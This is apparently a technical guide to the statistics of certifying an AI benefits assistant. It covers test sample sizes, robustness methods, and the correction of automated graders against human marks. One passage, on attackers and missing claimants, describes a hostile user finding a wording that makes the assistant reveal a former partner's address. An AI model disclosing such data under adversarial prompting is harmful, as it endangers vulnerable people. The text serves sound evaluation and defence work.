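In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) used calculations of this kind to assess the size of eight safety test sets. The sets were large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to test for a failure rate below 1 in 100, but not below 1 in 1,000.

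A person reading 2,995 transcripts at three minutes each would need about 150 hours, or four working weeks, and would have to repeat the work after an update. Software can search the same transcripts for planted addresses in minutes, but the numbers here hold only if it recognises every disclosure.

### Allowing some failures

A rule that permits no failures needs the fewest tests, but it rejects many good systems. The table shows how many tests the assessor needs at 95% confidence if the rule permits some disclosures, and how often two assistants that meet the stricter limit would pass.

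| Disclosures allowed | Tests for a limit of 1 in 100 | Tests for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing the stricter test, true rate 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing the stricter test, true rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

An assistant whose true failure rate is half the limit would still fail the zero-failure test more than three times out of four. If simulated conversations are cheap, the assessor should probably run more of them and allow a few failures.

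However, the assessor must choose the row in advance. Suppose the assessor extends the test to 4,740 conversations whenever the first 2,995 contain exactly one disclosure, and passes the assistant if no more appear. An assistant exactly at the limit would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Similarly, an agency that kept submitting the same borderline assistant for fresh tests would have a better than even chance of a pass within 14 attempts. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses a confidence bound that remains valid however often the assessor looks at the results, which is safer if the assessor can't commit to a number of conversations in advance.

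The same work describes a way to reduce the number of tests. If somebody can prove that a program is correct for all but a share w of its inputs, testing only has to cover the rest, and the number of tests falls by a factor of 1/w. Suppose the agency's engineers could prove that the assistant has access only to the claimant's own file. If 5% of conversations involve a joint claim, where the file also contains a partner's details, an overall limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow a rate of 1 in 50 within joint claims, and 149 clean tests on joint claims would be enough.

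But an assistant that passed this way could disclose a partner's details in nearly 2% of joint-claim conversations. Some of those partners have separated from the claimant and are afraid of them. The agency may want a stricter limit for joint claims, which would eliminate much of the saving.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe but set neither an acceptable failure rate nor a way to measure it. They propose certifying systems in two stages. First, an authority sets the maximum failure rate and the input domain, which is the range of variations in wording, formatting or sensor noise over which the system must behave consistently. The developer then estimates the failure rate using two statistical methods, RoMA and gRoMA, and the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than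 the maximum. Neither method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside assessor could repeat the second stage.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the first method for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories and give each category a confidence score. RoMA estimates how often small random changes to a picture would make the classifier confidently wrong:

1. Take a picture that the classifier gets right, and make many slightly altered copies (1,000 in most of the experiments).
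2. For each copy, record the highest confidence score that the classifier gives to any wrong category.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Use the average and spread of the scores to calculate how much of the curve lies above the threshold at which a wrong answer counts as a failure.

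In one worked example, the average wrong score was 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, which gives a robustness score of 95.9%.

RoMA can estimate a failure rate without observing any failures because it accounts for near misses. Under the zero-failure rule, copies with wrong scores of 0.59 and 0.05 both count equally as passes.

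A certificate needs more than a score for one picture, so *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) runs RoMA on a sample of pictures from one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far that average is likely to be from the true one. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average is worse than the sample average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). The inequality holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so it is safe but requires more values than necessary. To get a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence, an assessor would need about 1.5 million values, 500 times as many as under the zero-failure rule. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such a conservative bound may exclude systems that are safe enough.

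The published trial of gRoMA used 100 pictures per category. The robustness scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, with a margin of 5 percentage points, which is at least ten times any failure rate the trial measured. To get that margin, Levy and colleagues assumed they could estimate the range of possible scores from the spread of the ones they had, instead of using the full range from 0 to 1. With the full range, the inequality would have allowed up to a 61% chance that the true score was more than 5 points worse than the estimate.

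The scores also leave out ordinary mistakes, because both methods start from pictures that the classifier already gets right. The classifier in the gRoMA trial was 93.7% accurate, so it misclassified about 1 in 16 unaltered pictures, but none of those errors lowered its scores of over 99%. An assessor using gRoMA would have to measure ordinary accuracy separately.

### The braking system and the aviation limit

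Levy and Perl's main example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit for the most critical functions, such as flight control, of one failure in a billion operating hours. They divide the allowed failures among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, and the sum of the results must stay within the limit. This is a sensible way to set priorities. For example, if a condition affected only 1% of driving, the system could fail 100 times as often in it as in a condition that was always present, and both would add the same amount to the total.

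They present the example as a proof of concept, without a measured failure rate, a number of images or values for how often each condition occurs. They say a developer could use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for this limit at 99% confidence. With the full range of scores, that is about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take 73 years to process at a billion images a second. The zero-failure rule requires far fewer tests, but *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that it would still take about three billion runs without a failure at 95% confidence.

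The units don't match either. The limit is per hour, while RoMA estimates a rate per altered image, and a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. To compare the two, someone would have to decide how many missed images amount to a failure to brake.

Aviation reaches its one-in-a-billion figure without running software billions of times. Its software standard, DO-178, requires developers to document and trace their work throughout, and reviewers can inspect the code. Nobody can yet review the weights of a large neural network in the same way. Jet engines, which Levy and Katz use as their example, are a better precedent. Engines fail occasionally, so manufacturers measure how often and use the figure in a safety analysis of the whole system. The benefits agency could likewise test the assistant against a limit of 1 in 1,000 and add a separate filter that blocks addresses.

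### How accurate RoMA is

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%, and they cite the 300-neuron networks used in aircraft collision avoidance as an example of networks small enough for the exact method. But in the original comparison, in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), the exact method finished on only six artificial networks, which had 64 hidden neurons each according to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023). It ran for 24 hours on each of the five aviation networks without finishing.

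The six networks also had high failure rates, from 10.6% to 95.4%. For the one that failed least, RoMA estimated 9.6% instead of 10.6%. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at that failure rate, but it is ten times the assistant's disclosure limit.

The aviation networks provide some indirect support. For each of the five, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* calculated a range that contains the true failure rate with at least 99% confidence. RoMA's estimates, between 0.8% and 2.8%, each fall inside the range for the corresponding network. But the ranges are 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide, which is too wide to provide evidence about failures as rare as 1 in 1,000.

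For very rare failures, RoMA's estimate depends on the scores following a bell curve. In the original RoMA study, fewer than 13% of the pictures produced normally distributed scores before the transformation. With it, the method gave a result for 82% of pictures in one experiment and 90% in another. An average over those pictures will be too optimistic if the rest are more fragile. The check for normality also can't show whether the curve still fits where the failures are. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, and a sample of 1,000 scores rarely includes one beyond four. To test the fit that far out, the assessor would need billions of samples, which RoMA was supposed to avoid.

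RoMA's assumption that scores are normally distributed can also fail for language models. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tried RoMA on two versions of BERT, a small language model that they used to label sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality check even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close to the exact figures, at 94.44% against 94.61% for one version and 93.94% against 93.84% for the other, but they lacked the guarantee that a certificate would need. Levy and Perl suggest testing a different kind of variation that gives normally distributed scores, such as word replacement. That may satisfy RoMA's assumption, but the test would then leave out typing errors, which claimants will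 still make.

The benefits assistant writes whole replies, so there is no single "wrong category" whose confidence score RoMA could record. The agency might be able to use RoMA on a component that sorts conversations into "difficult" and "routine", if that component reports its confidence scores. For disclosures, the assessor is better off counting failures.

### Tests that resemble one another

The zero-failure rule assumes independent tests, but software usually produces large test sets by rewording a smaller number of scenarios. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, so the second test adds little information.

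In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect using school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across problem sets. When they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and standard 95% confidence intervals, which assume independence, contained the true score only about half the time.

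Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tests per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between tests of the same scenario, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always give the same result. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of questions about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.9. Its questions therefore provide as much information as roughly 130 independent ones, about one-fortieth of their actual number.

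Suppose the assessor writes 60 disclosure scenarios and has software produce 50 wordings of each, for a total of 3,000 conversations. If ρ is 0.5, these are equivalent to about 118 independent tests, so a clean result supports a limit of only about 1 in 40, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent tests would support. Doubling the wordings to 100 per scenario would raise the effective number only from 118 to 119. More tests solve this problem only if they come from new scenarios.

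The assessor also needs a value for ρ. A run without failures can't show whether failures cluster, but earlier results can help. On a test of programming tasks, Qiu used the results of 10 AI systems to predict how much more a typical later system's score would vary if the tasks came from only a few software projects. The predictions were within 3% for designs with at least two projects. The agency could estimate ρ using results from an early version of the assistant that did disclose data.

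### Attackers and missing claimants

RoMA covers random faults, such as a scratched lens, but not deliberate attacks. The zero-failure rule has the same limitation when the tests are random samples of ordinary use. Suppose one wording in a million makes the assistant reveal an address. Ordinary claimants will almost never type it and random tests will almost never include it, but an abusive former partner who discovers it can use it every time. Running more random tests is a very inefficient defence against such a person.

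Better attackers help more. In Kaur's illustrative example, an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, that is as strong evidence that the system is safe as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts would be that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. To use this reasoning, an assessor would first have to try the attackers on systems known to be safe and systems known to be unsafe, because attackers who break into everything, or nothing, can't tell them apart.

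Even without an attacker, the test population may differ from the real one. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, explains the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar questions. The zero-failure rule applies to the broader population only if the tests are a random sample of it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes building a statistical model of real operating conditions and drawing test cases from it, because testers' existing cases often don't follow the real distribution. For the assistant, such a model would include how often claimants ask about each benefit, in which languages, and in what family situations.

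Somebody still has to decide what belongs in the model. Suppose 1% of real conversations come from separated couples with an old joint claim, and the assistant discloses the former partner's details in a fifth of those. The overall rate is then 2 in 1,000, twice the limit. If the test set included these couples in the right proportion, the chance of 2,995 tests without a disclosure would be about 1 in 400. If nobody thought to include them, and the assistant disclosed nothing in other conversations, it would pass however many tests were run.

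The assessor should show the list of scenarios to caseworkers, welfare advisers and claimants before the tests begin, because they are most likely to notice who is missing. They may know that separated couples write in but not how many do. In that case, the assessor can assume the highest plausible share, or test those conversations separately and state their failure rate on the certificate.

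## Checking automated graders against human judgement

These sample sizes all assume that the marking is correct. That is a fair assumption when software searches for a planted address, but less fair when an automated grader judges whether advice is acceptable. The grader could mark 10,000 answers in an afternoon, while caseworkers would need 833 hours at five minutes per answer, but the grader would get some wrong.

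To correct for the grader's errors, caseworkers mark a few hundred of the answers that the grader also marks. The assessor uses the disagreements in this calibration set to correct the grader's result on everything else. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of AI institutes, recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. *Grading the Grader* (2026) adds that evaluators should report this check alongside the score, because an uncorrected score mixes the system's mistakes with the grader's.

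### How a grader can pass a failing system

Suppose 85% of the assistant's answers are truly acceptable, so it falls short of the required 88%. Call this true rate t. The grader accepts 98% of the acceptable answers, which is its sensitivity, q₁. It rejects only 60% of the unacceptable ones, which is its specificity, q₀. Out of 1,000 answers, it therefore accepts 833 of the 850 good ones and 60 of the 150 bad ones, and reports a pass rate, p, of 89.3%. In symbols:

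p = t·q₁ + (1 − t)(1 − q₀) = 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.893

The assistant appears to pass. Grading more answers would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong number. With 10,000 graded answers, the 95% confidence interval around 89.3% runs from 88.7% to 89.9%, entirely above the requirement.

This grader would report 88% for an assistant whose true rate was 82.8%. It overrates every assistant with a true rate below about 95%, because below that rate the bad answers it accepts outnumber the good ones it rejects.

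Real graders can be even more lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well language models check feedback on 366 incorrect programs from high-school students. Even the best models, which accepted over 96% of valid outputs, rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would report a pass rate of 85.5% for an assistant that was right half the time.

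Youden's J, q₁ + q₀ − 1, summarises a grader's quality in one number. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a useless one and 0.58 here. J is also the share of any real change that shows up in the grader's pass rate, so if the agency raised the assistant's true pass rate by 10 percentage points, the pass rate from this grader would rise by 5.8 points.

### Biases in automated graders

Some of a grader's mistakes follow a pattern. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that graders choosing between two answers can be swayed by the order of the answers, their length, and whether a model from the grader's own family wrote one of them. An assessor should therefore avoid using a grader from the same family as the model the assistant runs on.

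A more capable grader reduces these biases but doesn't remove them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict 32% of the time for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12 to 15% of the time for the stronger MiniMax models. The measured bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. The benefits grader marks one answer at a time, so order doesn't affect its marks, but length might. If it prefers long answers, it would favour the ones that claimants with limited literacy find hardest to use.

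Taking a majority vote among a panel of graders may correct few errors, because the graders tend to make the same mistakes. The same study estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of Qwen3 graders, and 0.66 to 0.71 between those of MiniMax graders. By the formula for the effective number of tests, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 provide about as much information as 1.05 independent votes.

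The assessor can measure such biases with the statistical model proposed in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), in which each score depends on the grader and on properties of the answer, such as its length. By fitting the model to human and automated scores together, the assessor can estimate how much more the automated grader rewards length than caseworkers do.

### Two ways to correct the pass rate

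Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It simply solves the equation above for t:

t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.893 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.493 / 0.58 = 0.85

The assessor takes p from the large set of graded answers, and q₀ and q₁ from the calibration set. The denominator is Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. In the example, a 1-point error in p becomes a 1.7-point error in t. If J were 0.1, it would become a 10-point error.

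The other method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It takes the grader's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the grader's average error on the calibration set:

t = p − (grader's pass rate on the calibration set − caseworkers' pass rate on the calibration set)

In a typical calibration set of 400 answers, caseworkers would accept 340, or 85%. The grader would accept about 333 of those and 24 of the 60 that caseworkers would reject, for a total of about 357, or 89.3%. Its acceptance rate is 4.3 points too high on average, and subtracting this error gives the caseworkers' rate of 85%.

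### How much uncertainty remains

Both methods recover the right answer here because the example uses the true error rates. An assessor has only estimates of these rates, and the methods differ in how much uncertainty those estimates add. Suppose the grader marks n = 10,000 answers, and both the grader and the caseworkers mark another m = 400, chosen at random. Of those 400, m₁ = 340 are acceptable and m₀ = 60 are not. The approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

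For human marks alone, the variance is:

t(1 − t)/m = 0.85 × 0.15 / 400 = 0.000319

For Rogan-Gladen, Lee and colleagues give:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²
= (0.0000096 + 0.0000900 + 0.0000417) / 0.3364 = 0.000420

For prediction-powered inference, the formula comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*:

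p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − t)(1 − q₀) + t(1 − q₁) − (p − t)²]/m
= 0.0000096 + (0.06000 + 0.01700 − 0.00185)/400 = 0.000197

| Method | Variance | 95% margin | Interval around an estimate of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 0.000319 | 3.5 points | 81.5% to 88.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.000420 | 4.0 points | 81.0% to 89.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.000197 | 2.8 points | 82.2% to 87.8% |

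Only prediction-powered inference puts the whole interval below 88%. To get the same margin without the grader, caseworkers would have to mark about 646 answers, so the grader saves them roughly 20 hours. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is only as precise as one from 304 human marks, so the assessor would have done better to ignore the grader than to use that method. It is less precise because it has to estimate specificity from just 60 unacceptable answers and then divides the error by J.

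In practice the estimate won't be exactly 85%. Allowing for that, the whole interval would fall below 88% about 57% of the time with prediction-powered inference, 39% with human marks alone and 31% with Rogan-Gladen.

A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's marks by a weight, λ, so that a poor grader has less influence. At λ = 0, the estimate uses human marks alone, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best weight in the example is about 0.74, which reduces the margin to 2.6 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, and that with the right λ its variance is no higher than with human marks alone. But the assessor has to estimate the right λ, usually from the same few hundred marks.

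### When the grader is worth using

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate beats human marks alone, assuming an unlimited supply of graded answers and a large calibration set:

t(1 − t) ≥ [(1 − t)·q₀(1 − q₀) + t·q₁(1 − q₁)] / J²

In the example, the left side is 0.128 and the right side is 0.157, so even unlimited grading would not make Rogan-Gladen worthwhile. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the method to help at any true rate. At 90% each, it helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Certification usually concerns systems that are right more than 83% of the time, so the grader has to be very accurate.

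Seven language models were tested as graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it. An assessor therefore can't assume that a grader that met the condition on one task will meet it on another.

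The correction removes the bias. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 human marks. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where false positives and false negatives roughly cancel out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

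On real Chatbot Arena votes, with 10% of the data used for calibration, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models studied. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to show whether a system has reached 88%.

The correction can also make rankings less accurate when the grader is already good. Uncorrected marks from GPT-4.1 put the six models in the right order in 86% of trials. Correcting them with a small calibration set reduced this to 46%, because the correction added more error from noise than it removed from bias. With 40% of the data used for calibration, the correction raised the figure from 61% to 75%. Uncorrected marks from Gemini 3 Flash never gave the right order, and correcting them with even the small calibration set raised the figure to 37%.

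Chen and colleagues proved that, with a randomly chosen calibration set and large samples, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. For pass/fail marks, PPI++ with the best weight does as well as any standard method can. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the grader was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

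They also tried the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and a random tenth of them served as the calibration set. The graders predicted the votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

| Method | Average width of 90% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 |
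| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals are so wide that they are almost useless, since a win rate can only be between 0 and 1. But Chen and colleagues did not compare these methods with human marks alone. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than that of the best method in the table. In theory, PPI++ should match human marks alone, but *No Free Lunch* (2025) stresses that it still depends heavily on the small human-marked sample, however many answers the grader marks. With a weak grader and only about 50 human marks, an assessor may as well use the human marks alone.

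### Choosing the answers that people mark

Prediction-powered inference needs a calibration set that resembles the large set, which in practice means a random sample of it. If the assessor instead collected equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers, to learn more about the grader's mistakes, the grader's average error on that set would be 19 points, and subtracting it from 89.3% would give about 70%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 85%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where that share differed between the two sets, and they prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

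They also show how to choose the mix. If the grader is fairly accurate, the best ratio of unacceptable to acceptable answers is approximately:

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

The assessor first marks a pilot set of perhaps ten answers of each kind to estimate q₀ and q₁ roughly. In the example the ratio is 0.54, so the 400 marks should cover about 140 unacceptable answers and 260 acceptable ones. This reduces the Rogan-Gladen margin from 4.0 to 3.4 points, slightly smaller than the margin from human marks alone.

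Nobody knows which answers are unacceptable until a caseworker has marked them, so finding 140 unacceptable ones by random sampling would mean marking more than 900 answers. The assessor can't pick answers that the grader rejected, because that would distort the error rates the set is meant to measure. Writing bad answers on purpose is quicker, but they may be easier to spot than the assistant's real mistakes. If the grader caught 80% of the invented mistakes but only 60% of the real ones, the correction would give 88.8%, and the failing assistant would appear to pass.

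For the benefits assistant, a random sample with prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the human marks come from a different mix of answers and there is good reason to think the grader's error rates are the same in both mixes. Whether marks from one version of a system can be reused for the next is a question for retesting.

### Moving the pass mark instead

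*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for certification, which moves the pass mark instead of correcting the grader's score. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 88% would score 91.0% with this grader, so the new pass mark starts there. It is then raised to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. With the 400 marks in the example, and a 5% risk of passing an assistant exactly at the limit, the pass mark becomes 92.8%, well above the assistant's 89.3%.

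This method makes the effect of a poor grader easy to see, because the pass mark rises as the grader's error rates become less certain, but it gives up some statistical power. Prediction-powered inference usually detected good systems more often in the paper's experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of a chatbot's replies.

An assessor should not use the calibration set to choose a grader. An assessor who tries ten sets of grading instructions and keeps the one that agrees best with the caseworkers is partly selecting for luck, which increases the risk of passing a bad system. The assessor should choose the grader using a separate set of human marks, and nobody should change it after that.

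### Whether human marks deserve to be the standard

All these methods treat the caseworkers' marks as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements, but this is often optimistic. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The automated grader was also less reliable where people disagreed. On a yes-or-no scale, it matched the most common human label 80% of the time when three or four people had chosen that label, and 75.5% when only two had.

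A grader's measured accuracy also depends on whose marks the assessor compares it with. Three graders in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) agreed with one annotator 80 to 90% of the time and with another 90 to 95%. The annotators marked different samples, which may explain some of the gap, but one grader was also stricter than the first annotator about borderline claims. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreements between whole pools of annotators on individual items. The agency's requirement specifies trained caseworkers, so their judgement is the standard, although welfare advisers might mark the same answers differently.

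The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people would sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between graders, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two caseworkers mark the same answers, each accepts 85% of them, and their verdicts match on 90%. If they marked independently, they would both accept 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% and both reject 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they would agree on 74.5% by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

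Agreement on 90% of answers sounds high, but these caseworkers both accept 80% of the answers, both reject 10%, and split on the remaining 10%. Each of them therefore accepts a third of the answers that the other rejects. Whether the assistant passes depends on what the assessor does with the split answers:

| Rule for the answers on which they split | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable unless both accept | 80% |
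| Count half of them as acceptable | 85% |
| Leave them out | 88.9% |
| Acceptable if either accepts | 90% |

The assistant would reach 88% under two of these rules. Leaving out the disputed answers removes the difficult cases and turns a fail into a pass. The agency and the assessor should choose the rule before anyone marks an answer.

Kappa can also measure how closely a grader agrees with people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, the automated grader agreed with human annotators nearly as closely as they agreed with one another. The grader and the annotators agreed on 86.7% of items, with a kappa of 0.71, while the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76.

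Agreement with human markers is encouraging, but it isn't enough for a certificate, because kappa doesn't show which way the errors go. The benefits grader agrees with the true marks on 92.3% of answers, with a kappa of about 0.66, and still passes a failing assistant. A grader with the same agreement but equal numbers of errors in each direction would report the correct 85%. The assessor should therefore publish sensitivity and specificity separately. A comparison with people can also mislead if the people are poor markers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace annotators, and warns that somebody could make a model look good by choosing weak annotators.

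### Rubrics, double marking and adjudication

Better marking starts with a rubric, a written guide to what each mark means. For the benefits assistant, the rubric might say that an answer is unacceptable if it gives a wrong deadline or leaves out a step the claimant has to take, but not merely because it is curt. The rubric should include marked examples, especially borderline ones. The assessor should have caseworkers try it on answers that will not be in the calibration set, and rewrite any instruction they interpret in different ways.

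The automated grader should use the same rubric as the human graders. RAND, a US research organisation, found that giving a grader a single rubric reduced its error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than any of the more elaborate methods RAND tried. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently gave worse results than simpler approaches. In several cases the grader matched or beat human graders, but those people were not experts, so the result doesn't show that an automated grader could replace caseworkers.

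In blind double marking, two people mark each answer without seeing each other's marks or the grader's, and a third person, the adjudicator, settles their disagreements. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) checked its grader in a similar way. Two of its authors marked 200 outcomes independently, then agreed on a final label for each. The grader matched 186 of these labels (93%), but its errors were still too many to ignore, since allowing for them moved one of the paper's certified upper limits from 0.20 to 0.15.

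Double-marking 400 answers would take the agency's caseworkers about 67 hours. If they disagree on 40, and the adjudicator spends 15 minutes on each, that adds 10 hours. Double-marking only some of the answers would take less time. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert marked 320 responses, and a second re-marked 100 of them without seeing the first set of marks. This shows how consistent the marking is, but it leaves any mistakes in the other 220 uncorrected.

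Some disagreements remain even with a good rubric and a careful adjudicator. If the cause is a gap in the benefit rules, the agency's policy staff should decide the right advice, and caseworkers should mark all the affected answers again. In other cases both marks are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that ratings of helpfulness, factuality and toxicity can have several correct values, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. One caseworker may think an answer should mention a discretionary payment, while another thinks doing so would raise false hopes.

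Forcing a single mark on such answers hides the disagreement. The assessor could instead define the true rate as the chance that a randomly chosen caseworker would accept a randomly chosen answer, and record the share of caseworkers who accepted each answer. Prediction-powered inference still works, because it uses only the average difference between the grader's marks and the caseworkers'. The report should also give the results under the strictest and most lenient rules for accepting an answer. If the assistant passes under only one, the agency needs to know that the result depends on a judgement about what good advice is.

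### Graders and rare failures

A calibration set of 400 random answers is of little use for disclosures. If disclosures occurred at a rate near the limit, the set would probably contain none, and the assessor would learn nothing about how often the grader misses them. Prediction-powered inference would improve on human marks alone only if the grader disagreed with people in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations behind their test may be less precise when failures are rare.

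The assessor can instead write conversations that contain known disclosures, mix them with clean ones, and count how many the grader catches. Suppose it catches half, which in the terms used here is a specificity of 0.5. At the limit of 1 disclosure in 1,000 conversations, the grader would then flag a real disclosure in only 1 in 2,000. The zero-failure rule has to use this lower rate:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 5,990

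The assessor therefore needs about 5,990 conversations with no disclosure found, instead of 2,995. With a grader that caught 90% of disclosures, the assessor would need only about 3,330. According to Kaur, once it is impractical to run more tests, a fixed set of test prompts can reveal a very rare harm only if detection improves.

The figure of one half is an estimate. If the grader caught 50 out of 100 planted disclosures, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 41%, so a cautious assessor would run about 7,300 conversations rather than 5,990. A sensitive grader will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 clean conversation in 100, a person would have to check about 60 of the 5,990, which would take about three hours at three minutes each.

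Doubling the sample works only if the planted disclosures resemble the real ones. Suppose half of the planted disclosures are full addresses and half are paraphrases of addresses, and the grader catches every full address but none of the paraphrases. It would appear to catch 50% of disclosures, but an assistant that disclosed data only by paraphrase would pass a test of 5,990 conversations, or any larger number. The assessor should therefore measure the grader separately on each kind of disclosure, and have people read conversations in which the assistant opened a file containing somebody else's details, whether or not the grader flagged them.

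## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to certify

By this stage, the assessor has thousands of automated results, several hundred marks from caseworkers, a small user study and interview notes. These measure different things in different units, and the assessor has to combine them into a single decision on whether to certify the system.

### Weighted scores and separate minimums

The simplest method is to score each requirement out of 100 and take the average. Suppose the assistant gets 96 for acceptable answers, 94 for protecting data, 92 for helping claimants with limited literacy, and 40 for getting difficult cases to staff. The average is 80.5, so the assistant would pass if the pass mark were 80, even though most difficult cases did not reach staff.

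Giving the handover more weight doesn't solve this, because the result can depend on a difference in weight that nobody could justify. If the other three requirements share the remaining weight equally, the assistant passes when the handover counts for 25% of the total and fails at 26%.

The assessor should set a separate minimum for each requirement and refuse the certificate if the assistant misses any of them. Averaging across requirements would let good answers make up for lost cases, but a claimant whose case is stuck in a queue gains nothing from someone else's clear answer. Averages still make sense within a requirement, for qualities that can compensate for one another, such as brevity and friendliness.

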